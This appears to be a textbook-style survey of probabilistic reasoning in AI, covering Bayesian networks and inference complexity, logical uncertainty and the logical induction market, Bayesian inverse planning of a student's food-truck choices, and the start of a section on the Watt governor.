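A network needs far fewer numbers than a full distribution. In Heckerman's example, Mr Holmes's neighbours Watson and Gibbons both phone to report his burglar alarm. An earthquake can also set off the alarm, and the radio would report an earthquake. A full distribution over these six yes-or-no variables takes 63 numbers, and the network takes 12. They are also easier to obtain, because the arrows can run from cause to effect. Physicians prefer to estimate how often a disease produces a symptom, which is fairly stable, rather than how often the symptom indicates the disease, which changes with how common each disease is.

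### The dispute of the 1980s

When Heckerman published his result, most AI researchers thought probability unsuitable for their work. According to Simon Parsons, those who disagreed held the first conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 1985 because they felt the field was not giving them a fair hearing. Cheeseman (1985) took the strongest position in *In Defense of Probability*, claiming that "probability is all that is needed" and that even default logic is better understood in probabilistic terms. He argued that critics had confused probability with frequency. If a probability is a degree of belief, a doctor can assign one even for a patient unlike any in the records. In *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician Dennis Lindley (1987) challenged supporters of other methods to find a task that probability could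 not do better.

Pearl's argument was the most persuasive because explaining away is ordinary common sense and modular rules handle it incorrectly. His networks also kept much of what people liked about rules, because a modeller can fill in one probability table at a time.

Critics objected that probabilistic methods took too much computation and more data than anyone had. Jon Doyle (1983) preferred expert systems that reason from assumptions, which they adopt for stated reasons and can later withdraw. The logicists' best argument was McCarthy and Hayes's old objection about sentences with "for all" or "there exists". General knowledge consists mostly of such sentences, and a probability distribution over a few named variables leaves them out.

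Networks largely answered the objection about data, as the drop from 63 numbers to 12 suggests. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe judge that networks overcome many of the limitations of the method Shortliffe had helped to invent. The objections about computation and about "for all" have proved harder to answer.

### What networks leave out, and what they cost

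A plain Bayesian network has a fixed list of variables. The network for A, B and the symptom describes one patient. To model an infection that spreads within households, the modeller has to decide in advance how many people there are and copy the variables for each one. In first-order logic, one sentence, "everyone who lives with an infected person is at risk", covers households of any size. Probabilistic programs and Markov logic, which later combined the two languages, can express statements about "every" and "some" in a probabilistic model.

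Exact inference in Bayesian networks can also require a lot of computation. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that it is NP-hard. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

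The reason is that a network can encode a logical puzzle. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of clauses, each an "or" of three variables or their negations. In the network, each variable has a node with probability 0.5 of being true, and each clause has a node that is true exactly when the clause is. A chain of further nodes combines the clauses, so that the last node is true exactly when all of them are. The probability that the last node is true is the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ, so it is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. An estimate guaranteed to be within a factor of two of the truth would also reveal whether a solution exists, so such a guarantee is just as hard to give. Sampling does not avoid the problem, because a program that draws random patients from the two-disease network and keeps only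 those with the symptom discards 98 per cent of them, and with rarer evidence it discards nearly all.

Exact inference is nevertheless easy in many networks. The standard method groups the variables into overlapping clusters arranged as a tree. *Treewidth* is one less than the size of the largest cluster in the arrangement that makes that cluster as small as possible. Computing time grows in proportion to the size of the network but exponentially with the treewidth. At a treewidth of 20, the largest cluster has 21 variables, which have about 2 million combinations of values if each is yes-or-no.

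Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010), in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, argued that low treewidth is also necessary, so no algorithm can handle arbitrary networks of unbounded treewidth in polynomial time. Their proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows at least exponentially with the number of variables. They pointed out that this is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, since an algorithm for 3-SAT could take less than exponential time but more than polynomial time.

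In October 2026 AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic found such algorithms. The algorithm in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also counts the solutions, and so gives the exact probability of the last node in a network that encodes a 3-SAT puzzle. The proof of the bound by Kwisthout and colleagues therefore rests on a false hypothesis, though the bound may still be true. In the blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow stresses that the consequences of a false hypothesis need not be false. The new algorithms do not run in polynomial time, so P ≠ NP remains open and the NP-hardness results still stand.

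A similar conclusion still holds under different assumptions. In *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models*, Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha studied a close relative of Bayesian networks with undirected links. They showed that no family of network shapes with growing treewidth allows inference in time polynomial in the treewidth. Their main theorem assumed a slightly stronger form of P ≠ NP and a conjecture about graphs that Chekuri and Chuzhoy later proved in *Polynomial Bounds for the Grid-Minor Theorem* (2013). Only sharper versions of the result needed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Modellers therefore still have good reason to limit the number of parents per variable, which helps keep treewidth low.

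### A diagnostic system built on a language model

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Microsoft researchers compared a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO with a group of physicians on simulated versions of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Both had to decide what to ask and which tests to order. MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis about 80 per cent of the time and the physicians about 20 per cent. The physicians were not allowed to consult reference materials, so the gap would probably be smaller in ordinary practice.

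MAI-DxO is built around a language model, a neural network trained to predict text, rather than in the language of logic, probability or dynamical systems. It directs the model to play a panel of doctors who discuss the case. One member of the panel keeps a ranked list of diagnoses with probabilities and revises it after each finding. The model writes these probabilities as text instead of computing them from tables like those of a Bayesian network, so its construction does not guarantee that the probability of disease A falls back to 0.01 once a test has found B.

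## Uncertainty about mathematical facts

The tables of a Bayesian network determine the probability of each disease given the findings, but in a large network the calculation may take too long to help the patient. The doctor is then uncertain about the result of a calculation as well as about the patient. Uncertainty about a distant digit of π is purely mathematical. Computers have calculated trillions of digits, but nobody has the resources to find the 10¹⁰⁰th. Most people would say it has about a 10 per cent chance of being a 7, although the digit is already determined and no observation of the world would reveal it.

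Mathematicians have long held uncertain beliefs about conjectures. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) write in *Logical Induction* that Yitang Zhang's proof that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other tempted them to put more trust in the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2. They could not say how much more. They call doubt about such questions *logical uncertainty*. A person can work out an unknown digit of π by thinking for long enough, but has to look at a coin to learn how it landed.

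### Logical omniscience

The axioms of arithmetic determine the digit, because a finite calculation would either prove or refute the claim that it is a 7. Until someone completes the calculation, logic alone gives no reason to assign that claim a probability of 10 per cent rather than 90.

Probability theory allows values between 0 and 1, but its axioms rule them out for arithmetical facts if every possibility in Ω obeys the laws of arithmetic. "The digit is a 7" is then true in all possibilities or in none, so its probability is 1 or 0. Conditioning on any evidence E with nonzero probability cannot change this, because P(H and E)/P(E) is 1 when P(H) is 1 and 0 when P(H) is 0.

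Garrabrant and colleagues derive the same result from the rule that if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is a 7", since no structure that obeys arithmetic makes the first true and the second false. Anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain of the digit. The axioms thus require a reasoner to know every theorem, a requirement known as *logical omniscience*.

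A standard argument for the axioms is that people who violate them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets on which they are sure to lose. The philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990 that a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against someone just by knowing one logical fact that the other person doesn't. If the digit is a 7, someone who charges 10 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on a 7 loses 90 cents in every possible world. By this standard the 10 per cent answer is irrational, even though nobody can give a better one.

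Logics of knowledge have the same difficulty, as Jaakko Hintikka recognised in 1962. In most of them, an agent who knows a sentence also knows everything that follows from it. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) describes the remedy as a balance between how idealised the model is and how much logic its agents can do.

### Good and Hacking

The statistician I. J. Good saw in 1950 that full coherence requires omniscience and proposed a weaker condition for limited reasoners. The philosopher Ian Hacking suggested in 1967 that a person must assign probability 1 to a logical truth only after learning that it is a logical truth. Similarly, the person must satisfy P(A) ≤ P(B) only after establishing that A implies B.

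Hacking's rule permits a probability of 10 per cent for the digit, but it also permits 99 per cent. It constrains beliefs after a proof but barely constrains them before one, when a reasoner needs guidance. The statistician Leonard Savage, also writing in 1967, proposed a stronger requirement that a reasoner without other information should follow the rate at which similar claims are true. For a digit of π, that rate is about one in ten.

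### Probabilities over sentences

McCarthy and Hayes did not see how to attach numbers to sentences with "for all" or "there exists". The logician Haim Gaifman had published a method in 1964. He assigned probabilities to the sentences of a first-order language, giving 1 to every logical truth and adding the probabilities of sentences that exclude each other. He then tied each quantified sentence to its instances:

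P(there exists x such that ψ(x)) = the limit, as n grows, of P(ψ(0) or ψ(1) or ... or ψ(n)).

This works well for an endless row of swans or coin tosses, but *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that it is too strong for arithmetic. Any true sentence that a finite calculation can confirm has a proof, so it gets probability 1. A "there exists" sentence with a true instance also gets 1. If it has no true instance, every finite "or" in the formula gets 0, and so does the sentence. Repeating this for each further quantifier gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood. Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth, so no program can compute these probabilities, even one that may revise its answers for ever.

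Without Gaifman's condition on instances, a reasoner only has to assign probability 1 to every provable sentence and add the probabilities of incompatible sentences correctly. No program can compute such probabilities either. A program that approximated them to within 0.1 would return more than 0.9 for every theorem and less than 0.1 for every refutable sentence, and so separate the two groups, which logicians have proved no program can do. At best, a program can keep revising its estimates so that they converge on the probabilities, but the user never knows how close they are. Mercier and colleagues conclude that for finite beings such probabilities are as useless as ones that arithmetic cannot define.

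### A market in sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues accept that beliefs become coherent only in the limit, but want them to be sensible before then. They treat degrees of belief as prices in an imaginary market.

Each sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Every day a program sets a price for each share, and a price of 10 cents represents a 10 per cent degree of belief in the sentence. A second program keeps a growing list of theorems. On day n the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

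The traders are programs too. Each day a trader places orders that depend on the prices so far. A trader is *efficient* if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and the sentence joins the list on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day has spent $4.50 by the end of day 9, which is the most it can lose. From day 10 every share is certain to be worth a dollar, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever.

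A trader can also profit from two sentences A and B that nobody will ever prove or refute. If it buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, it pays $5. Once "A or B" appears on the list, at least one of them must be true, so the shares are together worth at least $10.

A trader *exploits* the market if it makes unlimited gains with limited losses. This means that the values of its shares and cash, calculated for every assignment of true and false that the list does not yet exclude, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficient trader exploits the market. This is weaker than the ban on Dutch books because it allows limited gains. A trader with the 10¹⁰⁰th digit built in can win 90 cents from a reasoner who says 10 per cent, but this single win does not violate the criterion.

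The main theorem is that a program can set prices that meet the criterion. The program lists all efficient traders, stops each one from losing more than a fixed budget, and merges them into one firm, giving less weight to traders further down the list. On day n it searches for prices at which the firm's orders would gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true. The firm's total gains therefore stay below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., which is $1. No efficient trader can exploit the market, because the firm would then exploit it too, since it copies a fixed fraction of that trader's orders and its losses on the others are limited.

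Such prices exist because a trader's orders must change continuously with the prices. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 or above would trade at every price, but one that moves gradually from buying to selling must do nothing at some price. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to many sentences at once.

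The construction takes its theorems from logic, and its prices are interpreted as probabilities, although on any given day they may violate the axioms of probability. It is also a process in time, since each day's prices depend on the list of theorems and on the earlier prices. Its "days" are steps in a calculation and have no length in hours, unlike the time in the thermostat's differential equation.

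### What the criterion guarantees

Every price converges, and the limiting prices are coherent. Theorems converge to $1 and refutable sentences to $0, and if two sentences are incompatible, the limiting price of their disjunction is the sum of their limiting prices. If a sentence's price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could keep buying low and selling high forever without ever holding more than one share.

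A second theorem concerns sentences that are easy to write down but slow to prove. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2 but take longer and longer to run as its input grows, with no general proof that the output is always one of these numbers. Each claim of the form "on input n the output is 0, 1 or 2" can still be proved by running the program. The price of the nth claim on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long the program takes to run. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

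The third theorem applies to the digits of π. Suppose a sequence of positions grows so fast that the list of theorems falls ever further behind in settling the digits there. Suppose also that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out an infinite subset of these positions where the frequency of 7 differs from one in ten. Then the price of "the nth of these digits is a 7" on day n approaches 10 cents. If the price stayed at 8 cents, a trader could keep buying and would profit on average.

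This supports the common-sense answer of 10 per cent, but only for the sequence as a whole. It does not show that the price for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit will be close to 10 cents on any given day. It also assumes that the digits are unpredictable, which Garrabrant and colleagues do not prove.

### Running time and finite dates

The program tries one set of prices after another until one works. To check each set, it considers every combination of true and false for the sentences in the firm's orders, and the number of combinations doubles with each added sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge the algorithm's "abysmal runtime" and do not intend it for practical use. The algorithm also cannot focus its computation on the question that a decision depends on.

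The other main limit is that no computable function can give, for every theorem and every threshold below $1, a day after which the theorem's price stays above the threshold. A faster computer would not remove this limit. With such a function, a program could decide whether any given sentence is a theorem by searching at the same time for a proof and for a price at or below some threshold after the day given for that threshold. One search would have to succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1. Logicians proved in the 1930s that no program can decide this for every sentence.

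Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a market's prices on any finite number of days does not affect whether the market meets the criterion. A market with absurd prices for its first billion days can therefore still meet it.

Researchers argued about how much this matters in the comments on *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum. One commenter said that much of theoretical computer science consists of long-run results, and that the paper's achievement was to show that its goals can be met together. Another replied that a long-run result encourages practical work only if good behaviour usually arrives in reasonable time, and that for logical induction no computable bound on that time exists.

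A third pointed out that one can limit how much a trader ever wins, even without limiting when it wins. The paper's proof gives such a limit. The tenth trader on the list, with a budget of $1, can gain less than $6,144 in total, so if it earns 10 cents from each mistake in the prices, it can profit from fewer than 61,440 mistakes. But the hundredth trader's limit in dollars has 31 digits, and a trader with useful information may come much later on the list. The sceptics are right that the paper gives no reason to trust the price of a particular sentence on a particular day.

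### Rival proposals and later work

In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), Marcus Hutter and colleagues kept Gaifman's condition and showed that probabilities with all the properties they wanted exist. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that no program can approximate these probabilities, even by revising its estimates forever. Logical induction gives up the condition, so the probability it assigns to a true but unprovable "for all" sentence can settle below 1 even though the probability of each instance approaches 1.

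MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, models fair bets on unproven statements by combining probability with the theory of algorithms, and finds that some subjectivity is unavoidable. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) sets a standard for choices rather than beliefs. An agent must repeatedly test every efficiently computable hypothesis and follow those that deliver the rewards they predict. Agents with limited computing power can meet this standard, though its guarantees also concern the long run.

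The market analogy is weakest for sentences that no finite calculation can confirm or refute. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) considers a computable rule that revises a share's value over time so that it tends to 1 if the sentence is true and to 0 if it is false. No such rule works for all sentences of the form "for every a there is a b such that for every c there is a d ...". Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the problem by never requiring these shares to pay out, so for such sentences their criterion rewards consistency with other prices and with the theorems, but not truth.

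Logical uncertainty also arises in proposals for AI systems that predict by Bayes' rule. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) considers claims such as "the exact posterior probability lies between 0.4 and 0.6". The data and the prior determine whether such a claim is true, but the predictor can only approximate the posterior. An intermediate probability for the claim reflects the predictor's limited computation, much as 10 per cent does for the digit of π.

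## Inferring a person's beliefs and goals with Bayesian agent models

Probabilities can measure confidence about what another person wants and believes, as well as about a disease or a digit of π. Suppose a student leaves his office to buy lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) serve the campus, but there are only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but he walks past it and around a building until he can see the far spot, which holds the Lebanese truck. Then he turns back and goes to the Korean truck. People who watch an animation of this scene conclude that he wanted Mexican food most and thought the Mexican truck was probably behind the building, although it never appears.

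In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) modelled only inferences about goals, for agents that could see the whole of a simple maze. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) used probability theory to model inferences about beliefs as well as desires, and compared the model with people's judgements. Both studies use *inverse planning*, in which the modeller works out how someone with given beliefs and desires would act, then uses Bayes' rule to infer the beliefs and desires from the actions.

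### How the student plans

A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) describes an agent that has to act without seeing everything that matters. The standard reference in AI is Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. A POMDP has these parts:

- A set of states. Here a state consists of the student's location and the truck, if any, in each spot. The contents of the far spot are hidden from him at first.
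- A set of actions, such as a step north or a step east.
- Transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a leads from state s to state s′. "Markov" means that this chance does not depend on anything that happened before s.
- Observation probabilities O(o | s), the chance of observing o in state s. The student sees whatever is in his line of sight.
- A reward for each state and action. Each truck's food has a value to the student, and every step has a small cost.

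The student cannot act on the true state, so he acts on a *belief state*, a probability distribution over the possible states. After an action a and an observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief state:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) × the sum over all s of T(s′ | s, a) b(s).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the modeller still has to scale the results to add up to 1.

The value Q(a) of an action is the total reward the student can expect if he takes it and then plans as well as his beliefs allow. Looking around a corner can therefore have a high value even though only food earns a reward. If the building had a window nearer to the office than the corner, the student might walk to the window first.

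People do not always choose the best action. The model allows for this with the *softmax* rule, which makes the probability of an action proportional to its exponentiated value:

P(a) = e^(βQ(a)) / the sum of e^(βQ(a′)) over all available actions a′.

When β is 0, every action is equally probable. As β grows, the student chooses the best action more and more reliably.

### Reasoning back from a detour

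The observer knows the path and wants to know the mind behind it. For a single action A, Baker and colleagues write Bayes' rule as

P(B, D, V, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | V, B₀) × P(V | S) × P(B₀, D, S).

S is the situation, V is what the student sees in it, D is his desires, and B₀ and B₁ are his beliefs before and after seeing it. From right to left, the factors are the observer's prior and the probabilities of what the student would see, how he would update his beliefs, and what he would then do.

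In a smaller version that shows the arithmetic, the student's favourite is either Korean or Mexican food, and the far spot holds either the Mexican truck or nothing. The Korean truck is two steps from the office. The corner from which he can see the far spot is two steps beyond the truck, and the far spot is one step past the corner. His favourite food is worth 10 to him and the other is worth 3. Each step reduces his utility by 1, and β is 1. At the start, the probability he gives to the Mexican truck being in the far spot is either 3/4 or 1/4. The observer gives each of the four hypotheses, one for each combination of favourite and belief, a prior of 1/4.

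A student who prefers Korean food gets 10 − 2 = 8 by going straight to the Korean truck and 10 − 6 = 4 by looking around the corner and coming back. A student who prefers Mexican food gets 3 − 2 = 1 by going straight to the Korean truck. If he thinks there is a 3/4 probability that the Mexican truck is in the far spot, the detour has an expected value of 3/4 × (10 − 5) + 1/4 × (3 − 6) = 3. With values of 1 and 3, the softmax rule gives the detour a probability of 0.881.

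| Favourite | Initial probability of Mexican truck | Value of going straight | Value of detour | Probability of detour | Posterior after detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican | 3/4 | 1 | 3 | 0.881 | 0.850 |
| Mexican | 1/4 | 1 | −1 | 0.119 | 0.115 |
| Korean | 3/4 | 8 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| Korean | 1/4 | 8 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.017 |

Because the priors are equal, each posterior is the probability of the detour divided by the sum of that column, 1.036. After seeing the detour, the observer gives a probability of 0.97 to a preference for Mexican food and 0.87 to the more hopeful belief.

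The two conclusions depend on each other because belief and desire jointly cause an action, much as two diseases can jointly cause a symptom. If the observer then learns that the student prefers Korean food, only the last two rows remain, and the two beliefs are equally probable again.

The inference also depends on what the student can see. If the building were glass, he could see from his office that the far spot was empty, and the detour would be a mistake whichever food he preferred. Its probability would be 0.018 under every hypothesis, so the observer would learn nothing about his favourite.

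### The food-truck experiments

In the first experiment, 16 people watched animations that varied the layout, the trucks present, the starting point and the path. On seven-point scales, they rated how much the student liked each truck and how strongly he had believed at first that the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. Baker and colleagues analysed 73 of their 78 scenarios. They left out the others because the path did not make sense for a rational agent, so the results cover only behaviour that fits the model's central assumption.

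In the second experiment, the 176 participants instead knew the student's preferences but not where the three food carts stood. He liked Afghan food best, then Burmese, then Colombian, and the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. Participants saw 19 paths and rated how probable each of the six arrangements of carts was. In one path, the student sees the north spot, goes to look at the west spot, and then returns to the north. The best explanation is that the Burmese cart is in the north and the Afghan cart is in the west but closed. If the Afghan cart had been open in the north, he would have stopped there, and if the Colombian cart had been in the north, he would have gone on to check the east.

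Baker and colleagues compared their model with three simpler ones. Two were simplified versions of the full model. In one, the student always knows where the trucks are, and in the other, walking carries no penalty. The third left out beliefs and desires and predicted ratings from cues such as whether the student moved towards a truck, using 10 fitted weights in the first experiment and 48 in the second. The table gives each model's correlation with the average human rating, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is none. To avoid favouring models with more adjustable numbers, they fitted each model to some scenarios and tested it on the rest.

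| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The cue model matched people's belief ratings almost as well as the full model did in the first experiment, although its predictions fell into two clusters with little variation inside them. The second experiment is stronger evidence for the full model, because the cue model did much worse there even with 48 weights. The 0.91 correlation for desires is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scenarios fell into seven broad types and people's desire ratings hardly varied within a type. Once Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual scenarios no longer correlated with those ratings.

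### What the model represents and what it leaves out

Probability theory directly represents several things here that a logical model would need extra components to handle. The observer infers the student's beliefs and desires together, with a degree of confidence in each that changes as he walks. The student's beliefs depend on what he could see, and they can be false. The observer can also learn about the world from the student's actions. If the student goes behind the building and does not come back, there is probably a truck there that he likes better than the Korean one.

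The model's time steps are not measured in seconds, so it does not predict how long an observer takes to reach a judgement or when, while watching, the observer will switch from one guess to another. Baker and colleagues place their theory at Marr's computational level and leave open which procedure people use. An observer might settle on the student's desires first and then work out his beliefs. The modeller's procedure considers every combination of beliefs and desires, which becomes intractable in more complex settings.

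The modeller sets the hypotheses in advance by listing the possible trucks, locations and preferences. If the student walked around the building to post a letter, the model would have to explain the detour by his taste in food, because an explanation missing from the list has a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise. Baker and colleagues leave open whether such models can handle nested thoughts like "Harold believes that Julie wants him to think she is beautiful", which logic and language build by combining simpler ones.

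### Agents inside the world they model

A POMDP also separates the agent from its world. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrate this in *Embedded Agency* with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, seeing only the screen and acting only through the controller, and he can hold every possible game in his head. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store a complete model of it, and she has to predict her own choices too. The student in the food-truck model is closer to Alexei, because his actions enter the world from outside and his belief state covers every arrangement of trucks.

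Emmy's size undermines a common assumption of Bayesian reasoning, called *realizability*, that the true state of the world has some probability in the prior. Bayesian prediction still has a guarantee without it. A forecaster can be scored by adding up log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to each event that happened, so that lower scores are better. A Bayesian's score is never worse than that of any hypothesis in its prior by more than log₂(1/prior), which is about 10 bits for a prior of 1/1,000, however long the forecasting goes on. But if no hypothesis is true, the posterior may swing back and forth forever, and estimates of hidden quantities such as beliefs and desires may be badly wrong, even when the observer predicts the person's movements well.

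Emmy's knowledge of herself causes another difficulty. Suppose she can take either $5 or $10 and is certain that she will take the $10. The probability of any outcome given that she takes the $5 is then 0/0, which is undefined. A POMDP avoids this by specifying transition probabilities for every action, including those the agent never takes, but this requires treating the action as an input from outside.

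Using proofs instead of probabilities does not solve the problem. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows its own program and searches for a proof that taking the $5 pays more than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5; otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If P were provable, an agent with enough time to search would find the proof, take the $5 and get $5. "I take the $10" would then be false, and in classical logic an "if" sentence with a false condition is true, so P would be true. By Löb's theorem, if we can prove that P is true whenever it is provable, we can prove P. So P is provable, and the agent takes the $5.

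These difficulties matter when two agents model each other. If each predicts the other by fully simulating it, neither simulation ever finishes. The difficulties do not affect the food-truck experiments, because the student in an animation cannot respond to the person watching him.

### Can a Bayesian model fit anything?

By 2011 psychologists had built Bayesian models of vision, word learning, reasoning and the control of movement, and the approach had drawn serious criticism. Matt Jones and Bradley Love argued that much of this work was not constrained by empirical evidence. *Is everyone Bayes?* (2011), a commentary on their article, sketches a proof that any behaviour is consistent with Bayesian rationality unless something restricts the priors, likelihoods and utilities. In the example above, halving β lowers the probability that the student prefers Mexican food from 0.97 to 0.81. Leaving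 β at 1 but starting from a prior of one in ten for that preference gives 0.76. A modeller who sets these numbers after seeing people's ratings can therefore match a wide range of answers.

*Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (Bowers and Davis, 2012) discusses, among other examples, a Bayesian model of why objects tend to look slower when contrast is low, as in fog. The model used a prior on which most things move slowly, and its creators conceded that they had no direct evidence for that prior. When other researchers found that fast objects often look faster at low contrast, modellers replied that a prior that rises at high speeds could fit that result as well.

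Goalkeepers are a similar example involving utilities. They save the most penalties when they wait to see where the ball goes, but they usually dive early. Researchers proposed that conceding a goal feels worse after standing still, so diving maximises a utility that includes the goalkeeper's feelings. Bowers and Davis pointed out that if goalkeepers had waited, researchers could have called that optimal too, by using a utility that counts only goals. Bowers and Davis also complained that Bayesian modellers rarely compare their models with non-Bayesian ones.

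In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) replied that the critics had confused models with frameworks. An experiment can refute the predictions of a particular model with stated priors, but it cannot directly refute a framework such as Bayesian modelling, the germ theory of disease or evolution by natural selection. Scientists judge frameworks by whether they keep producing successful models. Griffiths and colleagues also denied that Bayesian models have more adjustable parts than neural networks or systems of symbolic rules. They argued that the adjustable parts are easier to notice because a Bayesian modeller has to declare the priors, likelihoods and utilities. They added that most Bayesian modellers use optimal solutions to explain why people behave as they do, without claiming that people compute those solutions.

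In their rejoinder, *Is That What Bayesians Believe?* (2012), Bowers and Davis agreed that every kind of model has free parameters. They had stressed the flexibility of Bayesian models because modellers often present them as more constrained than other kinds of model. They added that a good fit is weak evidence for a particular prior, since a different prior and likelihood might fit just as well.

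The food-truck study supports Griffiths and colleagues on the narrower question, because the ratings were evidence against the two simplified models, which are also Bayesian. The full model also worked for a new kind of question in the second experiment. But Baker and colleagues fitted β to the ratings separately in each experiment, getting 2.5 and then 1.5, and a good fit with uniform priors does not show that people have uniform priors. The critics' objection is strongest where a modeller chooses a prior or utility to explain one result and never tests it on another.

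One safeguard is to check whether the data could distinguish between rival models. In *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling*, Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026) treat each artificial agent as a hypothesis about how a person does a task. Before analysing people's choices, they simulate choices from a known agent and test whether their analysis identifies that agent and its parameters. They also warn that a suitable cost function can make any pattern of behaviour optimal without explaining it.

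### Language models that write the agent model

Baker and colleagues built the food-truck model by hand. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (2025), Ying, Truong and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model that can also process images, for most of this work. It translates the instructions given to human participants into a formal description of the objects, properties and possible actions, written in the Planning Domain Definition Language. It then specifies the agent's possible goals and beliefs and what the agent can see, and converts each frame of the animation into symbols. A separate program does the inverse planning. The system therefore describes the world in a largely logical notation and uses probability to infer the agent's goals and beliefs.

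Ying and colleagues tested the system, called LIRAS, on the original food-truck scenarios. Its correlations with the human ratings were 0.80 for beliefs and 0.75 for desires. Gemini 2.0 Flash on its own scored 0.01 and 0.23, and OpenAI's o3, a stronger model trained to reason at length, scored 0.52 and 0.45. When Gemini received the formal description but had to answer without the inference program, it scored only 0.03 and 0.19, so misreading the pictures doesn't fully explain its failure.

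The advantage over o3 varied. In puzzles where a player collects keys to reach a gem, LIRAS scored between 0.74 and 0.79 and o3 between 0.52 and 0.81. The gap was widest when the instructions allowed players to reuse keys. In one such puzzle, both LIRAS and the human participants rated two gems equally probable as the player's goal because of this rule, while the other models still favoured one. These language models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better unaided.

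LIRAS reduces the modeller's work but does not eliminate it. Ying and colleagues had to specify the available actions and rules, including rules people would assume without being told, such as that nobody can walk through a building. The system works only on grids and other discrete settings, and it cannot yet handle the complexities of competition between agents.

Another hybrid, described in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025), uses a language model instead of a planner that calculates values to estimate how probable each action is under a given goal and belief. It then selects the hypothesis that makes the observed actions most probable. This is enough to answer a multiple-choice question about someone's goal, but selecting a single hypothesis loses the graded confidence that Baker and colleagues measured in people.

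## Feedback machines: the Watt governor and Ashby's homeostat

The student in the food-truck model looks, plans and acts in separate stages. Many controllers can't separate these stages, because the system they control keeps changing while they respond. A steam engine in a factory slows down when workers connect another machine to it and speeds up when the boiler pressure rises, but the machinery needs a constant speed. James Watt solved this problem in the late eighteenth century with the *centrifugal governor*, using a technique from windmills.

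In the Watt governor, a vertical spindle turns with the engine's flywheel. Two hinged arms hang from the spindle, each with a metal ball at its end. As the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise. A linkage then partly closes the throttle valve, so less steam reaches the engine and it slows down. As it slows, the arms drop and the valve opens again.

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor to argue that minds may not be computers. He thought that describing the governor's behaviour required differential equations, and that the same might be true of thinking.

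### The equation for the arms

The angle θ between each arm and the vertical obeys

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt.

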